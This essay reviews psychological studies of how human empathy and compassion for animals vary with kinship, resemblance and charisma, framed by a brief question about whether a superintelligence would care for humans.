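# Why people care more for some animals than others, and whether a superintelligence would care for humans

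## What it means to care about an animal, and how it is measured

People tend to feel most for species that are closely related to humans, look or act like humans, seem intelligent, or charm them. They tend to feel least for fish and insects.

In the spring of 2026, for example, a humpback whale kept stranding in the shallow Baltic off Germany. It was nicknamed Timmy, and German media sent push alerts and ran live blogs on its health, according to the Associated Press' *Autopsy planned for dead humpback whale brought ashore in Denmark* (2026). Rescuers gave up in April. Scientific American's *A major humpback whale rescue effort is attempting to do something extraordinary* (2026) covers a last attempt after that to move the whale by barge, but the whale died. Fishing boats catch herring by the tonne in the same sea, without any live blogs about the fish.

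This pattern raises the questions of what decides which animals people care about and what, if anything, the answer implies about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every field. The second question comes from an argument that if human care fades for creatures that seem remote or unappealing, a superintelligence might care for humans only if they seemed near or appealing enough to it. Testing this argument first requires separating the several meanings of "care" and "near."

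### What "care" covers

Empathy is sensing or understanding what another being feels. Its affective part is sharing the feeling, such as feeling a twinge in one's own foot when somebody steps on a cat's paw. Its cognitive part is working out what the animal is probably going through, which can strengthen or weaken the shared feeling. *Relationship between emotional intelligence and empathy towards humans and animals* (Gómez-Leal, Costa and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an observer who knows that a species is solitary and so does not read an animal's isolation as a sign of depression.

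Compassion is concern for another's suffering together with a wish to help. Psychologists often call it empathic concern. *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond* (Prato-Previde, Basso Ricci and Colombo, 2022) distinguishes it from personal distress, in which the observer is upset on their own account and becomes less likely to help. Moral concern is the judgement that a being's interests count, whatever one feels about that being. Willingness to pay or protect is what a person would give up for the animal.

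These often occur separately. A shopper can be sure that a laying hen in a battery cage is distressed, feel nothing in particular, agree if asked that the distress matters, and still buy the eggs. The whale shows a different gap, between feeling compassion for an animal and helping it. Stockin (2026), in *Whale strandings draw emotional responses. But repeated rescues can cause more harm*, wrote while the whale was weakening after several failed rescues. She worried that compassion was pushing people towards interventions that could make things worse for it.

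### What "near" and "appealing" cover

Phylogenetic distance is how distantly two species are related. The usual measure is divergence time, which is how many million years ago (Mya) their last common ancestor lived. Perceived similarity is how much an animal seems like a human in looks, movement or behaviour, whether or not it is a close relative. Charisma is a species' ability to make people like and notice it through its size, beauty, cuteness or fame. Perceived mind is the intelligence and capacity for feeling that people attribute to an animal, which may differ from what it actually has.

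The chimpanzee shows why researchers struggle to separate the four. Its lineage split from ours only six or seven million years ago, it has hands and an expressive face, it is famous, and people consider it very intelligent. If someone feels more for a chimpanzee than for a frog, any of the four could be the reason, or all of them. *Self-perceived empathic abilities of people with autism towards living beings* points out that most people can see that a chimpanzee has more in common with them than a frog does. Even someone who has never heard of evolution therefore detects relatedness indirectly, through resemblance. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, likewise treats phylogenetic distance as often a proxy for similarity of body and behaviour.

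An animal can score high on all four notions and still not be the one people favour most. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) gave Polish children and adults dilemmas about preventing harm, and both groups favoured humans over chimpanzees more strongly than over dogs. Living with an animal presumably affects how much people care about it in a way that none of the four notions quite captures.

### What each method captures and misses

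Rating scales are the easiest tool to use. People rate how much they like an animal, how far they would go to protect it, or how much they think it feels. Ragusa notes the usual weakness, that respondents adjust their answers towards what sounds good. An advantage of scales is that a respondent can rate every animal high or every animal low.

A forced choice removes that freedom. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, showed people pairs of photographs from a set of 52 species. Some raters picked the organism whose feelings they felt better able to understand. This measures what raters believe about their own understanding, and they may be wrong. Other raters picked the organism they would spare if both were in danger of dying. A species' score is the probability that raters choose it over another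 species drawn at random.

This method is good at separating animals that people would rate about the same, but it measures only relative preference. Write p(i, j) for the share of raters who pick species i over species j. Raters must pick one of the two, so p(i, j) + p(j, i) = 1, and if every pairing carries equal weight, the scores must average one half across all species. A population that loved all 52 species could therefore produce the same table as one that was nearly indifferent to them all.

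The life-saving question makes raters condemn one creature to spare the other, and some told Miralles and colleagues that they found this uncomfortable. The researchers concluded that the answers mix spontaneous feeling with views about which creature deserves to live. Raters chose to save the oak much more often than its empathy score would predict, and the tick much less often. The respondent's frame of mind also affects the answers. In studies with 3,288 participants, *Liking but Devaluing Animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) found that people asked to think emotionally favoured humans over animals less than people asked to deliberate did, but favoured dogs over other animals more.

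Bodily measures, such as skin conductance, pupil size, heart rate and brain imaging, are harder to fake. Ragusa reports that responses to suffering are generally stronger for mammals than for reptiles or insects. But these measures don't show whether a person feels for the animal or against it, since a racing pulse at the sight of a snake may be fear. They also don't show what a person would do. Faunalytics' *Empathy For Animals Does Not Have To Be Zero-Sum* reports that adults' brains and bodies react to pictures of animals in pain much as they do to pictures of humans in pain. Yet the same people usually save the human in a hypothetical dilemma.

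Donations come closest to showing what people will give up, at least when the money is real, but they also depend on how well the appeal is made. *The Complex Ways Humans Empathize With Other Animals* (Lucchesi, 2022) describes a television advertisement for the ASPCA, an American animal charity, that set footage of injured dogs and cats to a sad song. The charity raised $30 million within a year. The advertisement also made many viewers rush for the remote control, and a donation total leaves out people who found it too upsetting to keep watching.

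### Separating the two halves of empathy

The Animal Empathy Scale, which the psychologist Elizabeth Paul published in 2000, was the most popular questionnaire on empathy for animals for two decades. Its single score combines quite different things, including sadness at an animal's pain, irritation at dogs that jump up, and readiness to help a lost puppy. Half of its 22 statements mention pets, dogs or cats.

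Piazza, Leach and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Animal Minds and Mirroring Their Emotions*, tried to build a scale that more cleanly separates mirroring an animal's emotions from understanding them. They wrote one affective and one cognitive statement for each of 28 situations, from farming and animal testing to pest control. "Seeing a fish taken out of water makes me gasp for air too" is affective, and "Rats stuck in glue traps feel terror" is cognitive. A first sample of 150 people, mostly students at Lancaster University and their friends and family, rated their agreement with the 56 statements from 1 to 7. The researchers kept the 11 statements of each kind that best separated the two tendencies and gave those 22 to 301 British residents. When 271 of them answered again a week later, the results were similar.

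The two halves were related but distinct. They correlated at .34 in the first sample and .44 in the second, and a statistical model with two factors fitted the answers much better than a model with one. Average agreement was about 6 out of 7 on the cognitive statements and about 4 on the affective ones.

The difference between the cognitive and affective scores is not quite enough to conclude that people understand animals better than they feel for them. The affective statements describe rather extreme reactions, such as feeling pain in one's own hand at the thought of a coyote in a trap, and a compassionate person might honestly disagree with most of them. The two final lists also concern different animals. The cognitive score does show that people can believe animals suffer and still eat meat. In the first sample, the 112 people who described themselves as omnivores or meat lovers averaged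 6.1 on it, against 6.3 for everybody else.

Participants in the second study sorted 32 animals into two boxes, according to whether they felt a moral obligation to show concern for them. The number of animals they felt obligated to show concern for correlated more strongly with cognitive empathy (.47) than with affective empathy (.26), although Piazza and colleagues had expected the opposite. Once the researchers took account of cognitive empathy and a felt bond with animals in general, affective empathy no longer predicted this number.

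In the first study, people with more affective empathy ate less beef, pork and chicken and more meat substitutes. Cognitive empathy was linked only to eating less beef and pork. Neither kind of empathy had a detectable link to eating fish.

One reason for caution about the moral result is that the questionnaire's cognitive empathy score may partly measure belief in animal minds. People who agree that octopuses feel great pain when somebody cuts their arms are stating a belief about octopus minds, and the cognitive score correlated at .46 with a separate measure of belief in animal minds. Both samples were also British, and all the answers were self-reports.

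### Humans and koalas

A questionnaire records what people think they tend to feel. *Empathy Is Hard Work* (Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, 2019) introduced the empathy selection task, which instead records whether people choose to empathise when given the chance. Participants choose between two decks of cards. A card from the "Feel" deck shows a picture with an instruction to share the internal experience of whoever is in it, while a card from the "Describe" deck has an instruction to describe only outward details. With either deck, participants type three words to show that they did the task.

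Cameron, Lengieza and colleagues (2022), in *Empathic choices for animals versus humans*, adapted this task to compare humans with koalas. They chose koalas because people don't commonly regard them as food or pets. In the first experiment, 193 participants picked either a human or a koala to feel with on each trial. They picked the koala 33% of the time and rated feeling with koalas as more mentally demanding than feeling with humans.

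In Penn State's online article about the work, *Are people more willing to empathize with animals or with other humans?*, Cameron suggests that people may find it harder to understand a mind unlike their own. That may partly explain the preference for humans. But when participants in the first experiment only had to describe a human or a koala, they picked the koala even less often, 28% of the time. Listing the colour of a koala's fur requires no insight into its mind, so the preference looks more general than a reluctance to empathise with animals.

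In the next two experiments, with 192 and 197 participants, people no longer chose between a human and a koala. They were shown a picture of one or the other and chose whether to feel or to describe. For humans they chose to feel about 42% of the time, so they tended to avoid empathy. For koalas they chose to feel about 50% of the time, so they neither avoided empathy nor strongly preferred it. The effort ratings also reversed, with the extra effort of feeling over describing now greater for humans than for koalas. Telling half the participants that they would later have to say how much they would donate made no consistent difference.

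The evidence that mental effort explains these choices is weaker than the evidence for the choices themselves. Participants rated effort after choosing, and because of a programming error, only some of them rated the koala task. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, a small study using a version of the same task, found no correlation between rated effort and choosing empathy, though its margins of error were too wide to rule out a moderate one.

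The koala result doesn't extend to animals in general either, perhaps because koalas are unusually easy to empathize with. In *The effects of stereotypes about animals’ competence and warmth on empathy choice*, Swim, Guerriero and colleagues (2023) ran the feel-or-describe task on 173 and then 202 people, mostly students, showing them 16 species one at a time. The species were sorted into four groups by how competent and how friendly people generally think they are. Participants chose empathy less than half the time for every group, including the one with cats, horses and elephants. They chose it more often for animals seen as competent and, to a lesser extent, for those seen as friendly.

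Even so, the two sets of experiments show that a forced choice can badly mislead us about how much people care. When people had to choose between feeling for a koala and feeling for a human, they chose the human two times in three, and someone who saw only that figure might conclude that people would rather not feel for koalas. When they didn't have to choose between the two, people chose to feel for koalas more often than for humans. Rank matters a great deal when interests conflict and only one side can win, but a low rank is compatible with a lot of care or none.

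To tell whether people care less about an animal or not at all, a study needs a measure that allows an answer of zero. In their second study, Swim and colleagues asked participants to use a slider from $0 to $30 to show how much they would give to each species' welfare. The group made up of chickens, hippopotamuses, lizards and snakes had the lowest average, $8.94, about half that of the most favoured group. The money was hypothetical, so participants could choose a high amount without giving anything up, and the 16 species included no fish or insects.

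## Phylogenetic distance: concern falls as kinship grows remote

Phylogenetic distance is the easiest of the four notions to measure, because researchers can look up when two lineages split instead of asking people how humanlike, charming or clever an animal seems. Miralles and colleagues designed their survey of 52 species around this measure. They found that people's sense of understanding a species and their willingness to save its life both fall as the species becomes more distantly related to humans, but only up to a certain distance.

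### How the survey worked

Miralles and colleagues chose 47 animals (including humans), four plants and a fungus to represent the tree of visible life rather than the animals people know best. The set covers 24 branches that split from the human line at different times, from the chimpanzee (6.7 million years ago) to the plants (1,496 million years ago). They included several very different species from each large branch. For example, they chose a snail, a cuttlefish, a scallop, an earthworm, a beetle, a mantis shrimp, a spider and a tick from the branch that includes insects, molluscs and worms.

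The researchers also tried to limit the influence of fame and cuteness on the results. They left out domestic species, because people may have bred those partly for their looks or for how easily we empathise with them. They used a beluga instead of the more famous bottlenose dolphin. All the photographs showed adults, since juvenile features raise empathy for mammals. Each species had four photographs of different individuals, 208 in all, so that its score didn't depend on one flattering portrait.

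In November and December 2018, 3,509 people took the test online. The program randomly assigned each person the empathy or the compassion question, then showed them 22 pairs of photographs with no information about the species. Those with the empathy question clicked on a photograph to complete the sentence "I feel like I'm better able to understand the feelings or the emotions of", and those with the compassion question clicked on the individual they would spare "as a priority". The University of Montpellier's *Out of sight, out of mind* gives a turtle against a squirrel and a jellyfish against a cactus as examples of the pairs.

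Miralles and colleagues repeated three of the pairs at the end to check that raters were consistent. They excluded anyone who contradicted themselves on more than one of the three, along with minors, people who left data out and people without a European nationality. That left 2,347 raters, 1,134 who had answered the empathy question and 1,213 who had answered the compassion question.

Empathy scores ran from 0.12 to 0.91, and compassion scores from 0.08 to 0.79. Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond (2022) reused the empathy data in *Self-perceived empathic abilities of people with autism towards living beings mostly differs for humans*. The orangutan scored highest, with raters choosing it in 91% of the pairs that included it, and rockweed, a seaweed, scored lowest. Humans scored 0.87, slightly but significantly below the orangutan and about level with the gorilla and the chimpanzee.

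### The shape of the decline

The two sets of scores correlated at 0.87, so the species whose feelings raters claimed to understand were mostly the ones they would save. Both declined with divergence time, steeply at first and then more gently. For empathy, the published curve puts the fall in score, compared with a species at distance zero, at

fall = 0.0012*t* − 0.00000053*t*²

where *t* is the divergence time. With *t* in millions of years, the largest fall the formula allows is about 0.68. That is not far from the 0.79 between the highest and lowest scores, so this is presumably the right unit. For compassion the coefficients are 0.00078 and 0.00000039. Here is what the two curves give for a chimpanzee, a lamprey (a jawless fish) and a plant:

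| | Divergence time (Mya) | Fall in empathy score | Fall in compassion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 6.7 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Lamprey | 615 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Plant | 1,496 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The empathy score falls by about half the scale over the roughly 600 million years between the chimpanzee and the lamprey, but by only another 0.07 over the next 900 million, from the lamprey to the plant. Compassion falls less, and its curve puts plants slightly above the lamprey. This is weak evidence that people feel more compassion for plants than for lampreys, because the curve is a parabola and has to turn at some point.

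Response times fit this pattern. Raters decided about 0.17 seconds faster for every extra 100 million years between the two species' divergence times, presumably because a wider gap made the choice easier. They also took about 1.4 seconds longer on one question than on the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which. The slower question was empathy according to the results section and compassion according to the discussion. In the 2022 reanalysis, the empathy question took 6.6 seconds, which suggests that the discussion is right and that people took longer to decide whom to save.

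The 2019 paper reports that each million years of closer kinship adds 2.54 to the log-odds that raters choose a species, which cannot be right as printed. That would multiply the odds by nearly 13, so a species two million years closer to humans would win more than 99% of the time. Yet orangutans outscored chimpanzees, which are closer to humans by several million years. The direction of the effect is fine, but the true unit must be far larger, probably hundreds of millions of years. The team's later papers use the same unit, so I would not read anything into the size of those coefficients either.

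### Where the decline stops

Miralles and colleagues estimated where the decline ends by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break, with the position of the break estimated from the data. The break was at 611 Mya for empathy (95% confidence interval 518 to 703) and at 565 Mya for compassion, with a much wider interval (413 to 797). Beyond the break, scores no longer fell as distance increased.

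The empathy break lies close to the point where jawless fish such as the lamprey split from the human line. The researchers are cautious about this estimate and suggest that the floor may begin with organisms that have no head and no left and right sides, such as jellyfish, fungi and plants. Those split off 824 Mya or earlier, outside the confidence interval. But sea urchins, sea squirts and scallops, which have lost most visible traces of a head and two matching sides, score as low as plants, and this could have made the estimated break too recent.

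A forced choice produces a floor in the empathy scores even if people feel nothing for the lowest-scoring species. Suppose raters were indifferent to 20 of the 52 species, always chose any of the other 32 over them, and picked at random when two of the 20 came up together. Each of the 20 would win about half its contests with the other 19 and score about 0.19. In the actual data, roughly 20 species lie beyond the break, and the lowest empathy score was 0.12. The floor may reflect the bare recognition of a living being, as Miralles and colleagues suggest, but the scores show only that raters hardly distinguished between these organisms, not whether they cared about them a little or not at all.

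### A slope rather than a step

Many ethical views draw a line between living things. Humanism draws it around humans, pescetarians draw it between land vertebrates and fish, many animal welfare laws draw it around vertebrates, and vegans draw it around animals. Miralles and colleagues found no abrupt change in empathy at any of these lines. They conclude that people perceive differences of degree, and that the sharp lines come from ethical doctrine.

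The averages support a gradual decline in empathy, but they could do so even if no individual's empathy declined gradually. If one rater empathised equally with all mammals and with nothing else, another drew the line below birds, and a third drew it below fish, their combined scores would decline gradually even though each rater had a sharp boundary. With only 22 pairs per rater, and no species repeated across those pairs, the survey has too little data on each person to distinguish a gradual decline from a sharp boundary.

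The empathy question is also unlikely to reveal an ethical boundary, because a vegan who thinks that a prawn has as much right to life as a fox can still say they understand the fox better. The compassion question is a better test, and compassion scores follow kinship less closely than empathy scores do.

### Species that depart from the curve

Compassion and empathy scores diverge most clearly for the oak and the tick. The tick's compassion score is well below the minimum that other distantly related species share, so raters may actively dislike it rather than merely lack concern for it. An aversion to ticks would make sense, since they are parasites. But danger alone evidently doesn't reduce people's compassion for a species, because raters chose to save the great white shark more often than its empathy score or its kinship to humans would predict.

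The oak is harder to explain. Miralles and colleagues mention its slow growth, long life, symbolic importance and upright shape, which vaguely resembles a standing person. Like the shark, it is also large.

Sea squirts depart from the curve in a different way. They are more closely related to humans than any insect or octopus, but an adult sea squirt looks something like a small bag fixed to a rock, and its empathy score is among the lowest of any animal's. This fits the researchers' explanation that raters respond to humanlike features rather than to relatedness itself.

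Leaving out domestic species probably hides some other exceptions to the trend. Dogs and pigs are equally distant from humans, because their shared lineage split from ours before they split from each other. Rats are slightly closer to us than either. If people care more about dogs than about pigs or rats, phylogenetic distance can't be the reason.

### Who the raters were

Miralles and colleagues also checked whether raters' own characteristics changed how strongly their choices followed kinship. Age, knowledge of biodiversity, and views on hunting, fishing and the value of animal life mattered for both the empathy and compassion questions. Diet and the number of kinds of pet a rater owned mattered only for compassion, and sex mattered only for empathy. The diet result fits the idea that vegetarians differ from meat eaters more in whom they would save than in whose feelings they think they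 can read.

None of these traits removed the link with kinship. The team therefore argued in 2022 that cultural factors such as diet, ethics and knowledge can't explain it. The sample doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because all the raters were European adults who had volunteered for an online test. They may share many influences that the questionnaire didn't cover, including picture books full of mammals. The 2019 paper calls for studies of hunter-gatherers and pastoralists, who deal with animals very differently. *Empathetic perception of other living beings*, a page on the project from the French national research centre (CNRS), lists ethnic variation among the further questions.

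### Frowns, sweat and brain scans

The survey relied on self-reports and used still photographs of calm animals, which leave out movement, sound and suffering. Earlier laboratory studies showed people films and measured their bodily responses. According to the perception-action model, described in *Facial expression in humans as a measure of empathy towards farm animals*, perceiving another's emotional state automatically activates a similar state in the observer. Researchers measure bodily responses because some of that state should appear in the observer's face and body.

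Westbury and Neumann (2008) showed people films of humans and other animals in distress. They recorded the viewers' empathy ratings, the electrical activity of the muscle that furrows the brow, and brief rises in skin conductance, which reflect sweating. According to *Harnessing Virtual Reality to Influence Attitudes Toward Beef Consumption*, the ratings and both physical responses were higher for species more closely related to humans.

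Films of different animals are difficult to match, however, because a clip of an injured monkey may be sharper, closer up or more obviously distressing than one of an injured bird. *Empathy-Related Ratings to Still Images of Human and Nonhuman Animal Groups* (2015) describes a set of photographs developed to reduce this problem, showing humans, other primates, four-legged mammals, birds and reptiles in bad situations. Miralles and colleagues also cite Harrison and Hall (2010) and Prguda and Neumann (2014) as evidence that empathy is stronger for closer relatives among the vertebrates. But they point out that such studies dealt mostly with mammals, so the laboratory evidence is largely about animals closely related to humans.

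People's bodily responses don't always match their choices. Faunalytics reports similar reactions to humans and animals in pain, which is hard to reconcile with Westbury and Neumann's gradient, and even harder to reconcile with people's usual decision to save the human. Perhaps a picture of pain triggers much the same immediate reaction for any animal whose pain we can recognise, and people then consider whose life matters more. This would also fit the longer response times for the compassion question. Testing it properly would require brain scans of people looking at species from all along the curve, including fish and insects.

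### Children

If the gradient were built in, it should look much the same at every age. Dollion, Miralles and colleagues gave a shorter version of the empathy test to 308 French children aged 5 to 12 (*Influence of phylogenetic proximity on children's empathy towards other species*, 2025). This version used 35 of the original species, all vertebrates except two sea squirts, with 18 test pairs per child.

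The children's choices also followed kinship. Humans scored highest, at 0.76, and the lowest score was 0.08. Scores fell linearly, by about 0.07 for every 100 million years of divergence from humans, without levelling off. This is unsurprising, because the set included almost no species beyond the break in the adults' scores. The decline was steeper in older children, and steeper still in adults from the 2019 survey. Adults and children differed most on pairs that included a non-human primate.

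Dollion and colleagues infer that the gradient is not purely innate, and offer two explanations. As children gain experience reading emotions, they may find that it works better for mammals than for fish. Or they may specialize in humans, becoming more sensitive to humanlike signals and less sensitive to others. Infants change in a similar way with faces, getting worse at telling other primates apart as they get better at telling people apart.

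The children's circumstances give little support to the first explanation. Living with animals or in the countryside made no detectable difference to the gradient, although the study recorded only the animals in the home at the time. The empathy children reported for other children made no difference either.

Another possible explanation is that younger children guess more. If a child answers a third of the pairs at random, the gradient in that child's answers will be a third shallower, whatever the child feels. The researchers excluded 30 children for contradicting themselves on more than one of three repeated pairs, but someone who guessed every time would pass that check half the time. The comparison with adults is also weaker because the procedures differed. An experimenter sat with each child, explained the question with video clips of dogs, and then named both species aloud, whereas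 the adults saw only photographs on a screen.

Still, other work points to a change with age. *Becoming speciesist*, by Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, starts from the finding that children prioritise humans over animals less than adults do.

### Autistic adults

In the 2022 study, 202 adults who reported a professional diagnosis of autism, about two thirds of them with Asperger's syndrome, took the original empathy test. For every branch except humans, their scores were very close to those of the 2019 raters (a correlation of 0.99), though the differences between species were somewhat smaller. The fox scored highest, at 0.84, and the tick lowest, at 0.14.

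The exception was the human score, which was 0.53 among the autistic raters and 0.87 in the comparison group. The lower score put humans 22nd out of 52, roughly level with reptiles and amphibians. When choosing between a human and another mammal, the autistic raters picked the mammal 72% of the time, while the comparison group picked the human 76% of the time. Humans are at distance zero from every rater, so close kinship is not enough to make people feel that they understand someone.

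Miralles and colleagues suggest that human emotions are harder to read because people feign, hide and mix them, while animals express theirs more directly. They also note that people can correct someone who misreads them, which animals usually can't do. Autistic people may have been corrected more often, and so be more cautious about claiming to understand humans. If so, the score for humans partly measures confidence, and the high scores for other mammals may partly reflect a lack of correction.

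Some brain imaging is consistent with a difference specific to humans. In a study that Dollion and colleagues cite, Whyte and colleagues (2016) reported that animal faces engaged the brain's face-processing network in autistic adolescents, but human faces did not. This finding is about how the adolescents perceived faces, not how much they cared about the people or animals shown.

Dollion and colleagues also compared the children with these autistic adults, and found that kinship affected the two groups' choices about equally, except where humans were involved. The comparison used only pairs in which both species were in the children's set. This lowered the autistic adults' score for humans from 0.53 to 0.42, because it left out the pairs of humans with plants or insects, in which these adults had usually chosen the human.

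The autistic raters didn't answer the compassion question, so their low score for humans doesn't show whether they would save a person before a fox.

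## Similarity: which resemblances to humans count

The coelacanth, a large deep-sea fish, looks far more like a trout than a person, but it shares a more recent common ancestor with humans than with trout. Miralles and colleagues use this example to distinguish resemblance from kinship.

The coelacanth illustrates the distinction between kinship and visible resemblance well, but it would make a poor test. Its lineage and the trout's split from the human line within a few tens of millions of years of each other, a gap that would change the empathy score by only about 0.02 on the survey's curve. The sea squirt's low score is better evidence that people respond to what they see rather than to kinship itself, but it doesn't show which visible traits matter or why.

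### From a shared trait to a social response

Miralles and colleagues propose that people respond more strongly to animals that share more features with humans, an explanation they call the anthropomorphic stimuli hypothesis. Human features appeared gradually over evolution, a head before jaws and jaws before four limbs, so species whose line split from ours later share more of them. Even people who know no biology intuitively match these features to human ones. In their account, the match engages brain circuits that normally deal with other people, and viewers begin to treat the animal a little like a person.

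On this view, concern for animals is a by-product of concern for people. Prato-Previde and colleagues describe a similar proposal, that empathy for animals is a "side effect" of empathy for humans. They note that people also empathise more with humans who resemble them in looks, personality or race. Other species misdirect their care too. Miralles and colleagues mention capuchin monkeys that adopted a marmoset and terns that raised a gull chick, and cuckoos rely on such errors to get their young raised. The researchers doubt that people's care for animals was purely a mistake, since reading a wild mammal's mood could have helped early humans hunt or avoid it.

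The researchers proposed this explanation after they had their results. The survey supports the idea that people respond to visible traits, but it can't show which traits matter, because the researchers didn't add or remove any in the photographs. It also can't show whether social circuits are involved, because they didn't measure brain activity.

### Measuring resemblance

In four small studies published in 1993, the psychologist Scott Plous asked people how similar various animals are to humans. People mostly preferred to save the species they considered most similar, a tendency he called "positive assortative caring", by analogy with choosing a mate like oneself. According to Faunalytics' *Prejudice Towards Animals*, he later argued that comparing speciesism with racism and sexism can reveal how prejudice works in general.

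Perceived similarity has two problems as a measure. A dog counts as more similar to humans than a monkey does if people think it is. People may also see an animal as humanlike because they already love it, in which case affection causes the perceived similarity. Batt raised the first problem in *Human attitudes towards animals in relation to species similarity to humans* (2009) and pointed out that Plous used few species and grouped some together, so that all frogs counted as one animal.

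Batt tried to measure animals' similarity to humans without relying on people's judgments. She recorded dozens of traits for 40 wild species and for humans, including weight, number of limbs, eye position, diet, movement, social life, care of the young and lifespan. She then used a statistical method to combine these traits into a single distance between each species and humans. Separately, 71 non-biology students saw a grey line drawing of each animal for six seconds and marked how much they liked the species on a ten-centimetre line, with neutral in the middle.

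Average liking ran from 1.9 for the jellyfish to 8.2 for the chimpanzee. Its correlation with similarity to humans was 0.54, so similarity accounts for roughly 29% of the variation in liking between species. People liked the moth and the starfish much more than their similarity would predict, and the snake and the earthworm much less.

Batt's index doesn't quite match what people ordinarily mean by resemblance. One of her analyses grouped humans with the python, the emu and the shark as well as the chimpanzee. Many of the traits, such as whether an animal pairs for life, can't be seen in an outline drawing, so if they affected the ratings, students must have already known about them or guessed them from something visible. Related species also share many traits, so the correlation may partly reflect the kinship gradient.

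### The candidate cues

Batt's averages allow some comparisons that hold kinship constant, because the animals within each group below are equally related to humans. Dogs are as closely related to humans as pigs are, for example, and no bird is a closer relative than any other bird.

| Group | Average liking (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Birds | Owl 7.7, sparrow 7.2, eagle 6.5, goose 6.4, emu 4.8 |
| Lizards and snakes | Lizard 5.0, python 3.2 |
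| Bony fish | Trout 5.5, sea dragon 5.2, eel 2.7 |
| Insects | Moth 6.9, bee 2.3, beetle 2.3, housefly 2.1 |

Each species had only one drawing, so some of these gaps could come from how flattering the drawings were. The gaps are still a rough check on ideas about which resemblances matter.

The most basic resemblance that might count is having a front end and a back end. Miralles and colleagues argue that without them, a viewer can hardly match any of the animal's parts to human ones, which would explain why sea urchins and scallops scored very low. But Batt's students gave the starfish 6.3 and the scallop 5.8, which was also the badger's score. They gave the housefly, which has a head, eyes and legs, 2.1. People can evidently like an animal that has no visible head, though they may need to see a head to feel that they understand the animal.

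There is better evidence that faces and eyes matter, at least for attracting human attention. Ragusa cites Johnson and colleagues (1991), who found that newborns follow face-like patterns with their eyes. He also cites an eye-tracking study by Lazarus and colleagues (2021) as evidence that adults look most at mammals' faces, eyes and injuries, and look at reptiles and invertebrates more briefly or with less focus on any one part. In Batt's ratings, the owl, which has a flat face and forward-facing eyes, was rated above every other bird and even a monkey, the langur (7.3). None of this shows that faces make people care about an animal, since people also stare at things that frighten them.

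The most direct evidence about eyes comes from dogs. Nagasawa and colleagues (2015), as Ragusa describes their work, found that when dogs and people gazed at each other, oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, rose in both. Dogs that sniffed oxytocin gazed more, and this affected their owners too. Giving dogs oxytocin was an experimental intervention, but the study involved a domesticated species and dogs' existing bonds with their owners, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to an unfamiliar wild animal, such as a cod.

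An animal can have a face without making expressions that people can read. Mammals share many facial muscles with humans, but Ragusa notes that most fish and reptiles lack mobile facial muscles, and insects signal with antennae and scents that people can't read. This could explain why people struggle to see distress in a fish. But neither the owl nor the goose can smile or frown, so expression probably doesn't explain the owl's popularity. People can also learn to read unfamiliar signals, as riders do with a horse's ears.

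Voice is the cue with the least evidence. Ragusa argues that mammals' calls fall within a familiar range of frequencies and that the human brain has areas specialised for voices. However, he cites no experiment in which people cared more about an animal because of how it sounded. Miralles and Batt used photographs and drawings, so the gradient they found doesn't depend on hearing the animal at the time.

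Limbs and gait seem a more promising explanation, though the evidence is ambiguous. Infants pay special attention to the way living things move, and Ragusa suggests that a snake's movement clashes with what people expect of a body on two or four legs. The students liked the lizard more than the python and the trout more than the eel, but fear of snakes could explain both differences, since eels look rather like snakes. Walking on two legs doesn't seem to make an animal much more likable, since the emu, which walks and can't fly, was the least liked bird.

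An animal's parental behaviour could make people care more about it because empathy probably evolved in the care of offspring, as Prato-Previde and colleagues explain. Batt suggests that birds do well partly because many form pairs and raise their young together, as humans do, but her data can't separate the effect of this behaviour from that of song, feathers or familiarity. A better test would show some people a fish guarding its eggs and others the same fish swimming, then compare their concern for it. Ragusa recommends publicising parental care in unpopular species and mentions messaging experiments that support this, but he doesn't describe their designs or give any numbers.

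### The direction of the comparison

Resemblance depends on how people make the comparison as well as on the animal itself. An Australian advertisement for red meat stressed how much people have in common with other animals to sell meat. In it, the actor Sam Neill danced with an orangutan and said that eating meat was instinctive.

Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2011), in *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, investigated why a reminder of similarity might not help animals. They suspected that saying animals are like humans has a different effect from saying humans are like animals. Their reasoning came from a model by the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which people compare a subject with a reference point and give most weight to whatever is unique to the subject. In a simplified form,

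similarity = shared features − *a* × (features only the subject has) − *b* × (features only the reference point has)

where *a* is larger than *b*. Suppose somebody can think of ten features of humans and six of cows, and five of these are shared. Let *a* be 0.8 and *b* be 0.2. Comparing cows to humans gives 5 − 0.8 − 1.0 = 3.2, but comparing humans to cows gives 5 − 4.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. People know more about humans, so humans seem full of unique features when they are the subject.

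In the first study, 36 Australian students spent ten minutes writing about how humans and animals are similar. About half chose to liken animals to humans, and the rest likened humans to animals. The students then marked which of 26 animals they felt morally obliged to show concern for. The first group marked 20.4 on average and the second 14.1. The first group also credited a cow with more capacity for sensation (6.2 against 5.4 out of 7), but not with significantly more intellect. Because the students chose which comparison to make, these differences could simply mean that people who already care about animals prefer to liken them to humans.

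The second study set the direction of the comparison by giving students one of two editorials. Those whose editorial likened animals to humans marked 15.0 animals on average, and those whose editorial likened humans to animals marked 10.1. This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers dropped two people from the second group for marking more than 23 animals. If the list still held 26 animals, including those two would shrink the gap from 4.9 animals to under four and raise the *p*-value from .019 to between .07 and .09, based on the published averages and spreads. The editorials also differed in content, since one described animals as having choices and abstract ideas while the other focused on human hunger and lust.

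In the third study, which was better, Bastian and colleagues assigned each of 109 Canadian students to write about how animals are similar to humans, how humans are similar to animals, or how telephones are similar to computers.

| | Animals like humans | Humans like animals | Telephones like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived similarity of animals to humans (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 4.38 | 4.34 |
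| Animals owed concern | 14.6 | 10.7 | 10.9 |
| Speciesism (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 2.61 | 2.54 |
| Concern for marginalised human groups (0 to 100) | 82.8 | 71.4 | 77.0 |

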